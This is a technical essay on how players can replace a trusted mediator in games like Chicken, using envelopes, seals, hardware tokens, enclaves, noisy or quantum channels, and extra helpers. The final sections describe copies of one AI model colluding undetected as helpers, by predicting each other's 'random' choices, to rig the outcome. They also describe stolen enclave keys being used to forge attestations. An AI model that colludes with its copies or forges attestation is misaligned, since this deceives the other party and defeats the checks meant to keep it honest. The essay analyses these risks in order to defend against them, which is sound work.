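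The players sit in separate rooms. Society wants them to play (C,G), (C,H) or (D,G) with probability 1/3 each, so a trusted mediator picks one of these pairs at random and privately advises each player which action to take. Each player's expected payoff is then 10/3. The players would much rather toss a coin between (A,E) and (B,F), which are both Nash equilibria and would give each of them an expected payoff of 50, but they lack the one thing this requires, a random bit that both of them know.

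The mediator's advice does not contain such a bit. Suppose the players agreed beforehand to translate their advice into A or B and into E or F. When the row player hears C, the column player may have heard G or H, so the column player would have to translate both into the same action. When the column player hears G, the row player may have heard C or D, so the row player would have to do the same. Both translations would therefore be constant. Any plan that used the advice would end in a mismatch at least a third of the time, with unlimited losses.

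Now the players replace the mediator with a physical protocol in which the operator publicly opens five shuffled envelopes, revealing the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. The players can ignore their advice and play (A,E) if the 1 comes before the 2 and (B,F) otherwise. They each expect a payoff of 50, and neither gains by deviating. The protocol has computed the right advice and kept it secret, but its public randomness also lets the players coordinate on an equilibrium other than the intended one. Izmalkov and colleagues compare such common randomness to the pollution from producing energy.

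Even biased randomness is enough. Suppose the operator restarts a draw whenever the AND of two random bits is 1. Both players see how many attempts he needs, and this number is odd with probability 0.8. If they play (A,E) when it is odd and (B,F) when it is even, their expected payoffs are 80 and 20, so both do better than with 10/3.

The extra equilibrium benefits the players, but Izmalkov and colleagues gave a reason in 2005 to prevent it. The designer of such an arrangement wants outcomes that are good for others too. Two bidders who share a coin, for instance, could use it to decide which of them wins at a low price.

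### The security notions of 2005 and 2008

In the 2005 protocol, each hidden bit is split into several hidden permutations, one for each player. The bit is revealed only when these are combined. The players themselves take turns acting on the envelopes, and at the end they exchange their shares simultaneously so that each can open his own result. At each turn, a player has only one action that does not eventually abort the protocol, because any freedom of choice would let him send signals.

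In an example from the 2005 paper, the row player has one of two types, each with probability 1/2, and only he knows which. For the first type, both players get 2 if they play (U,L). For the second, both get 1 if they play (D,R). Every other outcome gives both players 0. Without communication, the column player's best equilibrium is the one where he always plays L, which gives him an expected payoff of 1. If the row player can send him one bit, the column player's expected payoff rises to 1.5.

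The 2005 protocol prevents such signals during normal play, but it still produces public random numbers, and any player can halt it by withholding his share. In the 2008 version, the players no longer hold the envelopes.

| | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hidden bits | Each player holds a share | The device holds all the envelopes |
| Who can stop the computation | Any player | No player, once the inputs are in |
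| What everyone sees | Numbers in random order | The same record every time |

After the shuffle, the 2008 device, which may be a machine or a person, privately reads the upper numbers, reseals them and packs each column into a large envelope again. It puts these large envelopes in the right order out of the players' sight, and only then opens the upper row in public. The numbers must be 1 2 3 4 5 every time, which proves that the device sorted the columns correctly. The device has seen the five numbers in random order, but it learns nothing about the hidden bit from them.

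Even the input stage can hide a refusal to take part. The device gives a player two large envelopes, one with a row for 0 and one with a row for 1. Out of sight, he leaves them in order to enter 0 or swaps them to enter 1, and the device opens whichever comes first. A player who does nothing has therefore entered 0. Concealing whether he acted takes extra equipment, so Izmalkov and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which everyone can see a refusal and the device enters zeros for any player who refuses.

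They claim that this gives a perfect solution for correlated equilibrium, but leave the details to a later version of the paper. Their general theorem also covers only probabilities that can be written with finitely many binary digits, which excludes the thirds in their own example. The three-envelope protocol produces these thirds for Chicken. The players see the operator fill three large envelopes, shuffle them, open one and destroy the other two, and they see the same thing every time. The operator has to open the envelope that comes out first, because if a player could choose one of the three, both players would see his choice, and in the four-by-four game the row player could use it to signal that he will play A.

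### Why ordinary messages cannot keep the record fixed

The four-by-four game also shows a weakness of cryptographic cheap talk, even when both players are bounded. As shown earlier, a protocol that reaches 10/3 for each player in Chicken yields oblivious transfer, which is more than the players need to toss a coin. Two bounded players who can replace the mediator by talking can therefore also reach 50 each in the four-by-four game, and no choice of protocol can prevent this.

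Restricting players to the messages a protocol prescribes does not help. As Izmalkov and colleagues explain in the 2005 paper, a player who wants to keep a secret must choose his messages partly at random, and any randomness lets him send signals that no observer can detect. In the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol, for example, the Preparer could keep re-encrypting his list until the last digit of the first ciphertext is the one he wants to send.

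Whether this matters depends on who chooses the protocol. Two players who only want the mediator's payoffs lose nothing by having further options, but a third party who wants them only to follow the mediator's advice cannot rely on cheap talk. He also cannot detect the problem by checking the protocol against the usual cryptographic definitions of security, because even universal composability, which guarantees that a protocol stays secure alongside others, permits a public random bit.

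### Earlier protocols with envelopes

Economists used envelopes before cryptographers did. *Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) asks when players can approximate a correlated equilibrium through a pre-game procedure without a mediator. Izmalkov and colleagues credit Ben-Porath with using envelopes inside larger envelopes. His result requires that each player has at least two different Nash payoffs, that all probabilities are rational numbers, and that each player expects a higher payoff than in his worst Nash equilibrium. The mediator's distribution in Chicken meets these conditions, because the Nash payoffs are 1, 2.5 and 5, the probabilities are thirds, and the expected payoff of 10/3 is more than 1. The approximation is a sequential equilibrium, so it does not depend on empty threats.

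*Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk* (2004), by Lepinski, Micali and colleagues, combines paper envelopes with encryption. In secure function evaluation (SFE), players jointly compute a function of their secret inputs. The protocol is completely fair, meaning that all players learn their results at the same moment. Two players cannot achieve this by exchanging messages alone. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that they cannot even toss a fair coin efficiently this way if one of them may stop early.

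Players in the mixed protocol exchange ordinary messages and sealed ballots. The ballots need not look alike, and no machine has to shuffle them, so the physical requirements are lighter than in the later protocols. Lepinski and colleagues report that the protocol reaches correlated equilibrium payoffs in any game, gives coalitions no additional power, and is exponentially more efficient than earlier ones.

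The ballots make the protocol fair, which solves the problem of a player who learns his advice first and then quits. Its secrecy still depends on a computational assumption, so an unbounded player could break the encryption.

In *The Security Power of the Ballot Box*, Lepinski and Micali (2005) drop the encryption. They state that players with envelopes and a ballot box can securely compute any function with a public result, even if all players but one collude, and "no matter how long they compute". Their definition of secrecy requires that, before the result becomes public, the cheaters' observations contain exactly zero information about the honest players' inputs beyond what the cheaters already knew. The paper gives definitions but leaves the proof to a later version, so the full proof of the related theorem in *Perfect Implementation* supports the claim better.

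The players can turn a public result into private advice by using secret random keys, as in the protocol of Khurana and Mughees. The result contains each player's recommendation, coded as 0 or 1, with his key added modulo 2, and only he can remove the key. The other player, even if computationally unbounded, learns nothing from the sum beyond what his own advice already tells him.

### Operators, isolation and scale

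All these protocols need somebody to handle the envelopes, but Izmalkov and colleagues argue that the players have to trust him with far less than they would a trusted mediator. A trusted mediator must compute correctly where nobody can watch, keep his computer free of viruses, erase every trace, and never reveal what he knows. A verifiable mediator knows nothing worth revealing, and the players can see any mistakes he makes. In the 2008 version, the players can replace the device halfway through without losing anything.

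The simultaneous exchange in the 2005 protocol also needs an operator. The paper suggests a device like the revolving drawers that banks and petrol stations use to exchange goods for cash, or a referee whom a court could punish for visible misconduct. A player could also operate the exchange, if he faced a penalty for distributing the envelopes wrongly.

The players must still trust the shuffle. Izmalkov and colleagues point to lotteries and casinos, where people bet large sums on the results of bingo machines and card shufflers. This shows that people accept such machines, but casino customers do not usually bring the best available sensors and computers. A player who faces a much stronger opponent should test the machine against that opponent's abilities or add a shuffle of his own.

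Isolation is harder to guarantee. The players must watch the same table to check the operator, but in the four-by-four game they must not share any random event. They could use whether the machine runs for an odd number of seconds, or whether a car passes outside, as a shared coin flip. They could also have agreed on a list of random bits the day before. Izmalkov and colleagues argue that an analysis should consider only the actions within the model, just as nobody blames a protocol when one player threatens another with a gun. That is reasonable for judging a protocol, but a fixed record still achieves its purpose only if the players share no other randomness.

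The 2008 device has a similar weakness, because it has access to random numbers that the players do not see. Izmalkov and colleagues say that revealing these numbers afterwards would be too late to matter. For correlated advice, this is true only once the players have acted. If the device revealed its numbers to both players after the protocol but before the game, they would have a shared coin. The players therefore have to stay isolated until they have moved. If the goal is only to reach 10/3 in Chicken, a shared coin does no harm, and the players need privacy only to read their slips.

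The number of operations grows in proportion to the size of the computation, and no shuffle involves more than five envelopes. At ten seconds per operation, the ten operations for Chicken would take less than two minutes by hand, but the 138,000 operations for two inputs of 150 bits would take 16 days without a break.

Izmalkov and colleagues concede that the players have to be in the same place, as in any protocol with envelopes, because somebody has to make sure nobody secretly opens one. A program cannot be physically present, so it would have to rely on a person or a camera to watch for it, or find an electronic counterpart of the envelope.

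## Hardware, physical channels and extra parties for players that are software

An AI system cannot seal an envelope, but a person or a machine can hold a physical object for it. If the object gives the players a commitment that protects both sides statistically, and therefore even against an unbounded opponent, they can toss a fair coin and reach convex-hull payoffs such as (3,3) in Chicken. To reach (10/3,10/3), they need oblivious transfer with the same protection, or an outsider who does part of the mediator's work.

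### Tamper-evident seals

*Basing Cryptographic Protocols on Tamper-Evident Seals*, by Moran and Naor, uses containers that anyone can break into, but when a container comes back, the sender can tell whether it was broken into. This requires less of the hardware than a box that nobody can ever break open, which is hard to build. It matters whether sealed containers look alike and whether an honest holder can open one without a key. A container that needs a key is called a weak lock, because a cheater can break it.

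| Type of seal | Coin flip | Commitment | Oblivious transfer | Fair payoff secured in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak locks that can be told apart | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Envelopes that can be told apart | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Weak locks that look alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10/3 |

Weak locks with serial numbers do not allow commitment because the sender knows everything that an honest receiver knows about her bit. If this information does not determine the bit, she can find a way to make him accept the other value. When the containers look alike, the receiver can shuffle them before he returns some, so the sender no longer knows which ones he kept.

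The weakest seals still allow a coin flip.

1. The row player prepares n groups of four locked containers. Each group holds two 0s and two 1s in random order. He sends them all to the column player.
2. The column player returns one container from each group.
3. The row player checks that the returned containers are still sealed, then unlocks the others. The result is the sum of the returned bits modulo 2.
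4. The column player opens the containers he kept. Every group contains two 1s, so his bits have the same sum. Three equal bits in a group prove that the row player cheated.

The column player may break some locks before he chooses, but this doesn't help him. Suppose he wants to return a 1. If the first container he opens holds a 0, each of the other three holds a 1 with probability 2/3, and if it holds a 1, that probability is 1/3. The average is still 1/2, and opening more containers doesn't change it, so no rule for when to stop raises his chances.

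The row player can bias the result only by falsifying every group, since one honest group makes the sum random. A group with three 0s and one 1 goes undetected with probability 3/4, so 20 such groups all go undetected with probability about 0.3%. He also sees the result first, but he gains nothing by refusing to unlock the containers, as in the earlier coin flip with a commitment.

Seals that look alike need not be perfect either. Suppose that in each transfer the sender learns the receiver's choice with probability p, and the receiver learns the item he did not choose with probability q. Moran and Naor use an earlier theorem that players can combine many such transfers into a nearly perfect one whenever p + q is below 1.

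### How often a peek must be caught

A seal doesn't prevent peeking. It only makes peeking risky, so its value depends on how often the other player notices.

In Chicken, a player who hears C expects 2.5 from obeying. If he can peek at what the other player heard, he dares when it was C and yields when it was D, so he expects (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Suppose the other player detects the peek with probability d before they move and switches to the equilibrium that pays the cheater 1. The cheater then expects 3 − 2d, which is more than he gets from obeying unless d is at least 1/4.

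More generally, if cheating pays g when nobody notices and obeying pays h, deterrence requires d ≥ (g − h)/(g − 1).

| What the cheater does | Undetected | Obeying | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the other's advice after hearing C | 3 | 2.5 | 1/4 |
| Reads both pieces of advice at once | 11/3 | 10/3 | 1/8 |
| Chooses the action pair himself | 5 | 10/3 | 5/12 |
| Forces a fair lottery | 5 | 3 | 1/2 |

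The lower figure of 1/8 is enough only if the players have to commit to peeking before they read their own advice. False alarms raise the required d. If an honest player who has heard C is punished with probability f, his expected payoff falls to 2.5 − 1.5f, so d must be at least 1/4 + 3f/4.

These probabilities are hard to guarantee with ordinary seals. Johnston and Warner (2006), in *Anti-Evidence Seals*, warn that the seals then in use were far too easy to spoof. If a seal reveals a break only when an expert examines it after the game has ended, d = 0 unless the cheater has left a deposit.

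### A token made by the stronger party

A tamper-proof token is a sealed device that runs a program. Its holder can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot look inside. In *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware*, Katz proposed replacing trusted third parties with such tokens. His protocol requires both players to build one and relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption.

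A weak player may be unable to build a hardware token that withstands a strong player's attacks. *David and Goliath Commitments* (Moran and Segev, 2008) therefore lets only the strong player, Goliath, make the token. The weak player, David, must ensure that the token cannot communicate with Goliath while David is using it, but he need not assume any limit on Goliath's computing power.

When Goliath commits to a bit, the token keeps him honest.

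1. Goliath picks two random strings a and b of k bits, stores them in the token and gives it to David.
2. To commit to a bit m, he sends David x, the sum modulo 2 of a, b and a string of k copies of m.
3. David sends the token a random string c. For each position, the token returns the bit of a if c has a 1 there, and the bit of b if c has a 0.
4. To open, Goliath reveals m, a and b. David checks them against x and the token's answer.

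Suppose a = 1011, b = 0110 and m = 1. The sum of a and b is 1101, so x is 0010. If David sends the token c = 1010, it returns 1110. He now knows one of the two bits in each position but not their sum, so he learns nothing about m from x. To open the commitment as 0, Goliath would have to change a bit of a or b in all four positions. In each position, there is a 1/2 chance that David already holds the changed bit, so the fraud succeeds with probability 1/16. Goliath could also program the token to answer dishonestly. But the token has no information about what Goliath will claim later, and Goliath does not know c, so his chance of success still shrinks exponentially with k.

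When David commits, he interacts mainly with the token, which cannot send Goliath any information it receives. But David could wait to use the token until he opens the commitment, after he has decided which bit he wants to reveal. He must therefore prove, before opening, that he has already used it.

1. Goliath stores four secret numbers s, t, u and v in the token. David sends it a random number a and gets back s, t and x = u·a + v.
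2. David tests Goliath with a random number c, and Goliath must answer s·c + t. This shows that s and t were fixed in advance, so the token cannot have used them to encode a.
3. David sends s and t to Goliath as proof that he has used the token. He also sends a random string b, and his bit m masked with a bit that depends on a and b.
4. To open, he reveals m, a and x, and Goliath checks that x = u·a + v.

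Let u = 7, v = 4 and a = 6, with arithmetic modulo 11. The token returns x = ua + v = 46, which is 2 modulo 11. To open the other bit, David would need a different a and the matching x. He knows one point on the line but not its slope, so all 11 possible values of the matching x are equally likely, and he guesses right with probability 1/11. Real tokens use much larger numbers.

Both commitments protect both sides statistically, which is impossible by exchanging messages alone. The players can therefore toss a fair coin and reach (3,3) without knowing who is stronger. Reaching (10/3,10/3) requires more, because the standard way to build private computation from commitments also assumes that some problem is computationally hard. Nico Döttling, Daniel Kraschewski and Jörn Müller-Quade removed that assumption in 2011. In their protocol, one player builds a single token that remembers earlier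 queries, which is enough for any joint computation with statistical security.

The assignment of roles follows the same principle as in the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol. If somebody breaks into the token, Goliath, who made it, loses his secrets, so the risk falls on the player best able to build a robust device. David's risk is that the token leaks information to Goliath. If it could radio c to him, Goliath would know which bits he could safely change and could open his commitment to either value. When David is a program, its operator has to keep the token in a shielded room and make sure that the token's power supply carries no signal. Moran and Segev mention a protocol by Damgård, Nielsen and Wichs that tolerates a limited number of leaked bits, but it requires tokens from both players and further computational assumptions.

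David's other work as the receiver is only adding and comparing bit strings, which a person who did not trust David's computer could do by hand. Each token handles a fixed number of Goliath's commitments. A version without this limit assumes that David cannot invert a one-way function, but does not assume this about Goliath.

### Enclaves as mediators

A secure enclave is a part of a processor's memory that is closed to the rest of the computer and to the computer's owner. A short program inside could do exactly what the mediator does. Players who never see the machine rely on remote attestation to check what program it is running.

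1. The processor loads the program into the enclave and computes a fingerprint of its code.
2. The program generates a fresh public key. The processor signs this key together with the fingerprint, using a signing key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. Each player checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on.
4. Each player sends the enclave a secret key under its public key. The program draws the action pair and returns each action encrypted for its recipient.

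This achieves every correlated equilibrium payoff, including (10/3,10/3), when the players are computationally bounded and cannot touch the machine. The players must trust the manufacturer, the program and whoever has access to the hardware.

In October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. For about $50 to $1,000, an attacker can insert a small circuit between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores, but it always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited these repetitions to recover the keys that sign attestations. Manufacturers replied that their products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks.

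A player with such a key can run the mediator's program on an ordinary computer, choose (D,C) every time and still send the other player a valid attestation. The probability of detection is then 0 instead of the required 5/12. So neither player should host the machine. They should also insist on attestation from one particular machine, since otherwise a key stolen from any other machine of the same type might be enough to forge it.

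An unbounded player can defeat a secure enclave without access to the hardware. He can compute the manufacturer's secret signing key from its public key and forge the attestation, or decrypt the other player's advice in transit. The enclave does not protect against him unless trusted people inspect the machine in person and deliver keys for unbreakable encryption by hand. In that case the players are relying on the inspectors and the chip, and attestation adds no security.

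### Noise, distance and quantum messages

A noisy line can do more than a clean one, because neither player knows which bits arrived correctly. If a line flips each bit with probability 0.1 and the sender transmits every bit twice, the receiver gets two different bits with probability 0.18 and learns nothing. Otherwise he gets two equal bits, which are right 98.8% of the time. The sender cannot tell which case occurred. This is close to oblivious transfer, and the players can refine it, so a suitable noisy line secures (10/3,10/3) against an unbounded player.

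A player with a better receiver may be able to cheat on a noisy line. Moran and Naor note that cryptographers have studied such "unfair" channels, where a cheater can lower the error rate. Ivan Damgård, Joe Kilian and Louis Salvail showed in 1999 that if honest players face an error rate of δ and a cheater can lower it to γ, the line is no more useful than a noiseless one once δ reaches 2γ(1 − γ). Suppose δ is 8%. If a cheater can lower it to 5%, the limit is 9.5%, so the players can still build commitments. If he can lower it to 4%, the limit is 7.7%, and they can't. Oblivious transfer requires the cheater's advantage to be even smaller. Internet links correct their errors automatically, so AI systems would need direct access to a radio or optical link whose noise neither side controls.

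Distance can enforce the simultaneous messages that a coin flip needs. Each player places a device at each of two sites 300 km apart, a distance light takes a millisecond to travel. At an agreed moment, the row player's device at the first site hands over a random bit, and the column player's device at the second site does the same. If both bits arrive within a millisecond of that moment, neither player can have seen the other's bit before choosing his own. Each player needs to trust only his own clocks and devices.

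Adrian Kent used the same idea in 1999 to build commitments. The devices must keep exchanging messages to maintain a commitment until the sender opens it, and a group in Geneva maintained one for 24 hours in 2016. Keeping the devices far apart lets the players achieve convex-hull payoffs but not (10/3,10/3). This is because both players know every message once the devices have reported back, so the argument that the players' remaining randomness is independent still holds.

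Dominic Mayers, and Hoi-Kwong Lo with H. F. Chau, proved in the late 1990s that quantum messages allow neither statistically secure commitment nor a perfect coin flip. Alexei Kitaev then showed that in any quantum coin flip, one player can force a given result with probability at least 1/√2, or about 71%. In Chicken, a player who forced his favourite result that often would raise his expected payoff from 3 to 3.83.

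But a lottery in Chicken needs only a weak coin flip. Carlos Mochon proved in 2007 that quantum protocols can make a player's bias in his own favour arbitrarily small. If a player can win with probability at most 1/2 + ε, cheating gains him at most 4ε, so unbounded players who speak in turn can come close to (3,3). Carl Miller showed in 2020 that the number of messages must grow exponentially in 1/√ε. Simon Neves and colleagues carried out a weak coin flip with single photons in 2023, using a protocol that gives a player some chance of catching a cheater. Lost photons remain a serious obstacle, since a player can pretend to have lost one.

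Lo also ruled out quantum oblivious transfer between unbounded players. By the earlier reduction, this suggests that quantum messages cannot secure (10/3,10/3) either.

### Dealing cards with one helper

Plain messages can do more when there is a third participant. The mediator's draw in Chicken amounts to dealing each player one card from a deck with one D and two Cs. Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, showed that three players can deal cards by telephone without relying on any computationally hard problem, provided that every pair has a private line and no two players collude. With a helper who gets no card as the third player, their protocol works as follows.

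1. Each player picks a secret code, which is a random renumbering of the three cards, and tells it to the helper.
2. The helper puts the cards in a secret random order. He gives each player a list that shows, for every place in this order, the card's number in the other player's code.
3. The column player picks a place and sends the row player the number listed there. The row player decodes it and knows his card.
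4. The row player picks a different place for the column player in the same way.

The players know which places they picked but cannot read the codes. The helper knows the codes but not which places were picked, so even an unbounded participant learns only what he should. As explained earlier, two unbounded players cannot do this without a helper.

The protocol protects the secrets only if the players follow the rules. Suppose the row player has drawn a C. In step 4 he can send the number from his own place, so that the column player receives the same C. The row player then dares and gets 5. If he has drawn the D, he deals honestly and also gets 5. Bárány and Füredi let the players check all the codes after the game, which is enough for poker players who settle their debts at the end but too late for a single round of Chicken.

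### Bárány's protocol with four participants

A fourth participant lets the players catch such fraud while they are talking. Imre Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four or more players can replace the mediator by talking. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) describes a version of his protocol. In Chicken, participants 1 and 3 could be the row and column players, with 2 and 4 as the helpers.

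Participant 2 picks a random position e in the list of action pairs and tells participant 4. Participant 1 picks a random reshuffling ε of the positions and tells participant 3. Together, e and ε determine the selected pair, but nobody knows both. Each participant then receives the selected position in a code he cannot read, along with a table that translates each coded position into his own action. For the column player, participants 1 and 2 share the code and supply the table.

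After the initial random choices, two participants independently send every message to its recipient. If one of them lies, the two copies differ and the recipient notices at once. If a participant chooses e or ε badly, the other choice still makes the result random.

After detecting a disruption, the players still need a way to proceed. Laclau and colleagues provide one by running eleven versions of the protocol in parallel: a main version, six in which a particular pair of players never communicates directly, and four in which one player sends nothing. If someone disrupts the first seven, the players identify him and use the version in which he was silent. He therefore gains nothing by disrupting, and the players don't need a punishment they might be reluctant to carry out. The result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which excludes empty threats, and it covers every correlated equilibrium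 with rational probabilities in any four-player game.

### How many participants a coalition requires

Several participants may cheat together. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) studies k-resilient equilibria, in which no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium also tolerates up to t players with unknown aims, such as a hacked helper. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) determines how many participants are needed to replace a mediator in such an equilibrium.

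| Enough participants if | What else they need | Works against unbounded players | Smallest n for k = 1, t = 0 | Smallest n for k = 2, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing beyond private channels | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment and known payoffs | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast, and a small error | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography, and a small error | No | 2 | 3 |
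| n > k + t | Cryptography, certified public keys, and a small error | No | 2 | 3 |

Each limit is exact in that below it, some mediated equilibrium cannot be achieved under those conditions, though others may be. The punishment in the second row must leave every participant worse off than the equilibrium does. In Chicken, daring does this to either player, but a helper with nothing at stake would need, for example, a fee that he loses if the talk breaks down. Three-player protocols of this kind cannot always finish within a fixed number of rounds, because punishment becomes less effective as a known last round approaches, but their expected length is finite.

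The first three rows assume that only the recipient can read a private message. An unbounded player who taps the line may be able to break ordinary encryption, so the participants can carry random keys to each other in advance or use quantum key distribution. Quantum physics can protect two honest participants from a third who listens in, but it does not protect two players from each other. *A Byzantine Agreement Protocol for Game Theorists* (Āzacis and Vida, 2025) shows how two stages of private messages can replace a public broadcast.

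All these limits assume that messages arrive on time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a participant cannot tell a refusal from a delay. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that players can still replace the mediator if n exceeds 4k + 4t, though their strategies must specify what happens if the talk never ends. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that this bound is tight for three or more participants when k = 1 and t = 0. Two players on such a network therefore need three helpers instead of two. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) extends the results to sequential equilibrium, where n must exceed 3k if messages arrive on time and 4k if they may be delayed.

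### Helpers that are copies of the stronger player

The easiest helpers for an AI system to find may be copies of itself. If these copies favour the system, Bárány's protocol fails. The row player, as participant 1, chooses ε, and a copy of him, as participant 2, chooses e. Together they can select (D,C) every time, and nobody can detect it because both were free to choose. Lepinski and colleagues objected to the whole family of protocols on the grounds that any two colluders can set everyone's payoffs undetected.

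The thresholds give the number of independent participants that would make up for this. If c helpers side with the stronger player, the coalition has k = c + 1 members.

| Helpers that side with the stronger player | Helpers needed if n > 3k | Of these, independent | Helpers needed if n > 2k | Of these, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

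Each copy requires two more independent helpers if there is neither broadcast nor punishment, and one more if there is either. If all helpers are copies, no number of them is enough. These thresholds apply here only with caution, because the theorems start from equilibria that withstand every coalition of size k, and the mediator's equilibrium in Chicken does not withstand a coalition of the two players, who could agree on (D,C). The underlying method of secure computation still fits the case in the table, because a coalition of one player and his helpers learns only that player's advice.

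Copies of a model can collude without exchanging messages. If participant 2 lets the model "pick a random position", participant 1 may predict the choice by running the same model on the same prompt, and then pick the ε that leads to (D,C). Random choices should therefore come from a physical source that other copies cannot reproduce. Using models from different developers reduces the risk, but a strong player might disguise a copy as an independent helper. The other player should choose enough helpers himself to meet the threshold, and should count any he cannot vouch for as part of the coalition.

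### A model as the mediator

Some 2025 proposals give the whole task to a trusted model. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a capable model could act as the third party in problems too complex for cryptography. It would keep no memory between tasks, and strict rules would limit what it may receive and reveal. Matthew Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues combine AI agents with enclaves so that an investor learns an inventor's idea only if he pays for it. The agents inspect the idea and settle the payment inside the enclave. Because agents make mistakes, the proposal caps their spending.

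These proposals depend on the same hardware and attestation as any other enclave, so they are not secure against an unbounded player or a host who can attack the memory. Both sides must also trust the model's judgement. If the model is a copy of one player, the other player has the same reason to distrust it as to distrust a helper, and with only one mediator there is no independent majority to outvote it.

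A model is useful when the mediator has to interpret documents or weigh arguments. It only adds risk when the task is to draw one of three action pairs, because a few lines of code can do the same job and both players can check every line.
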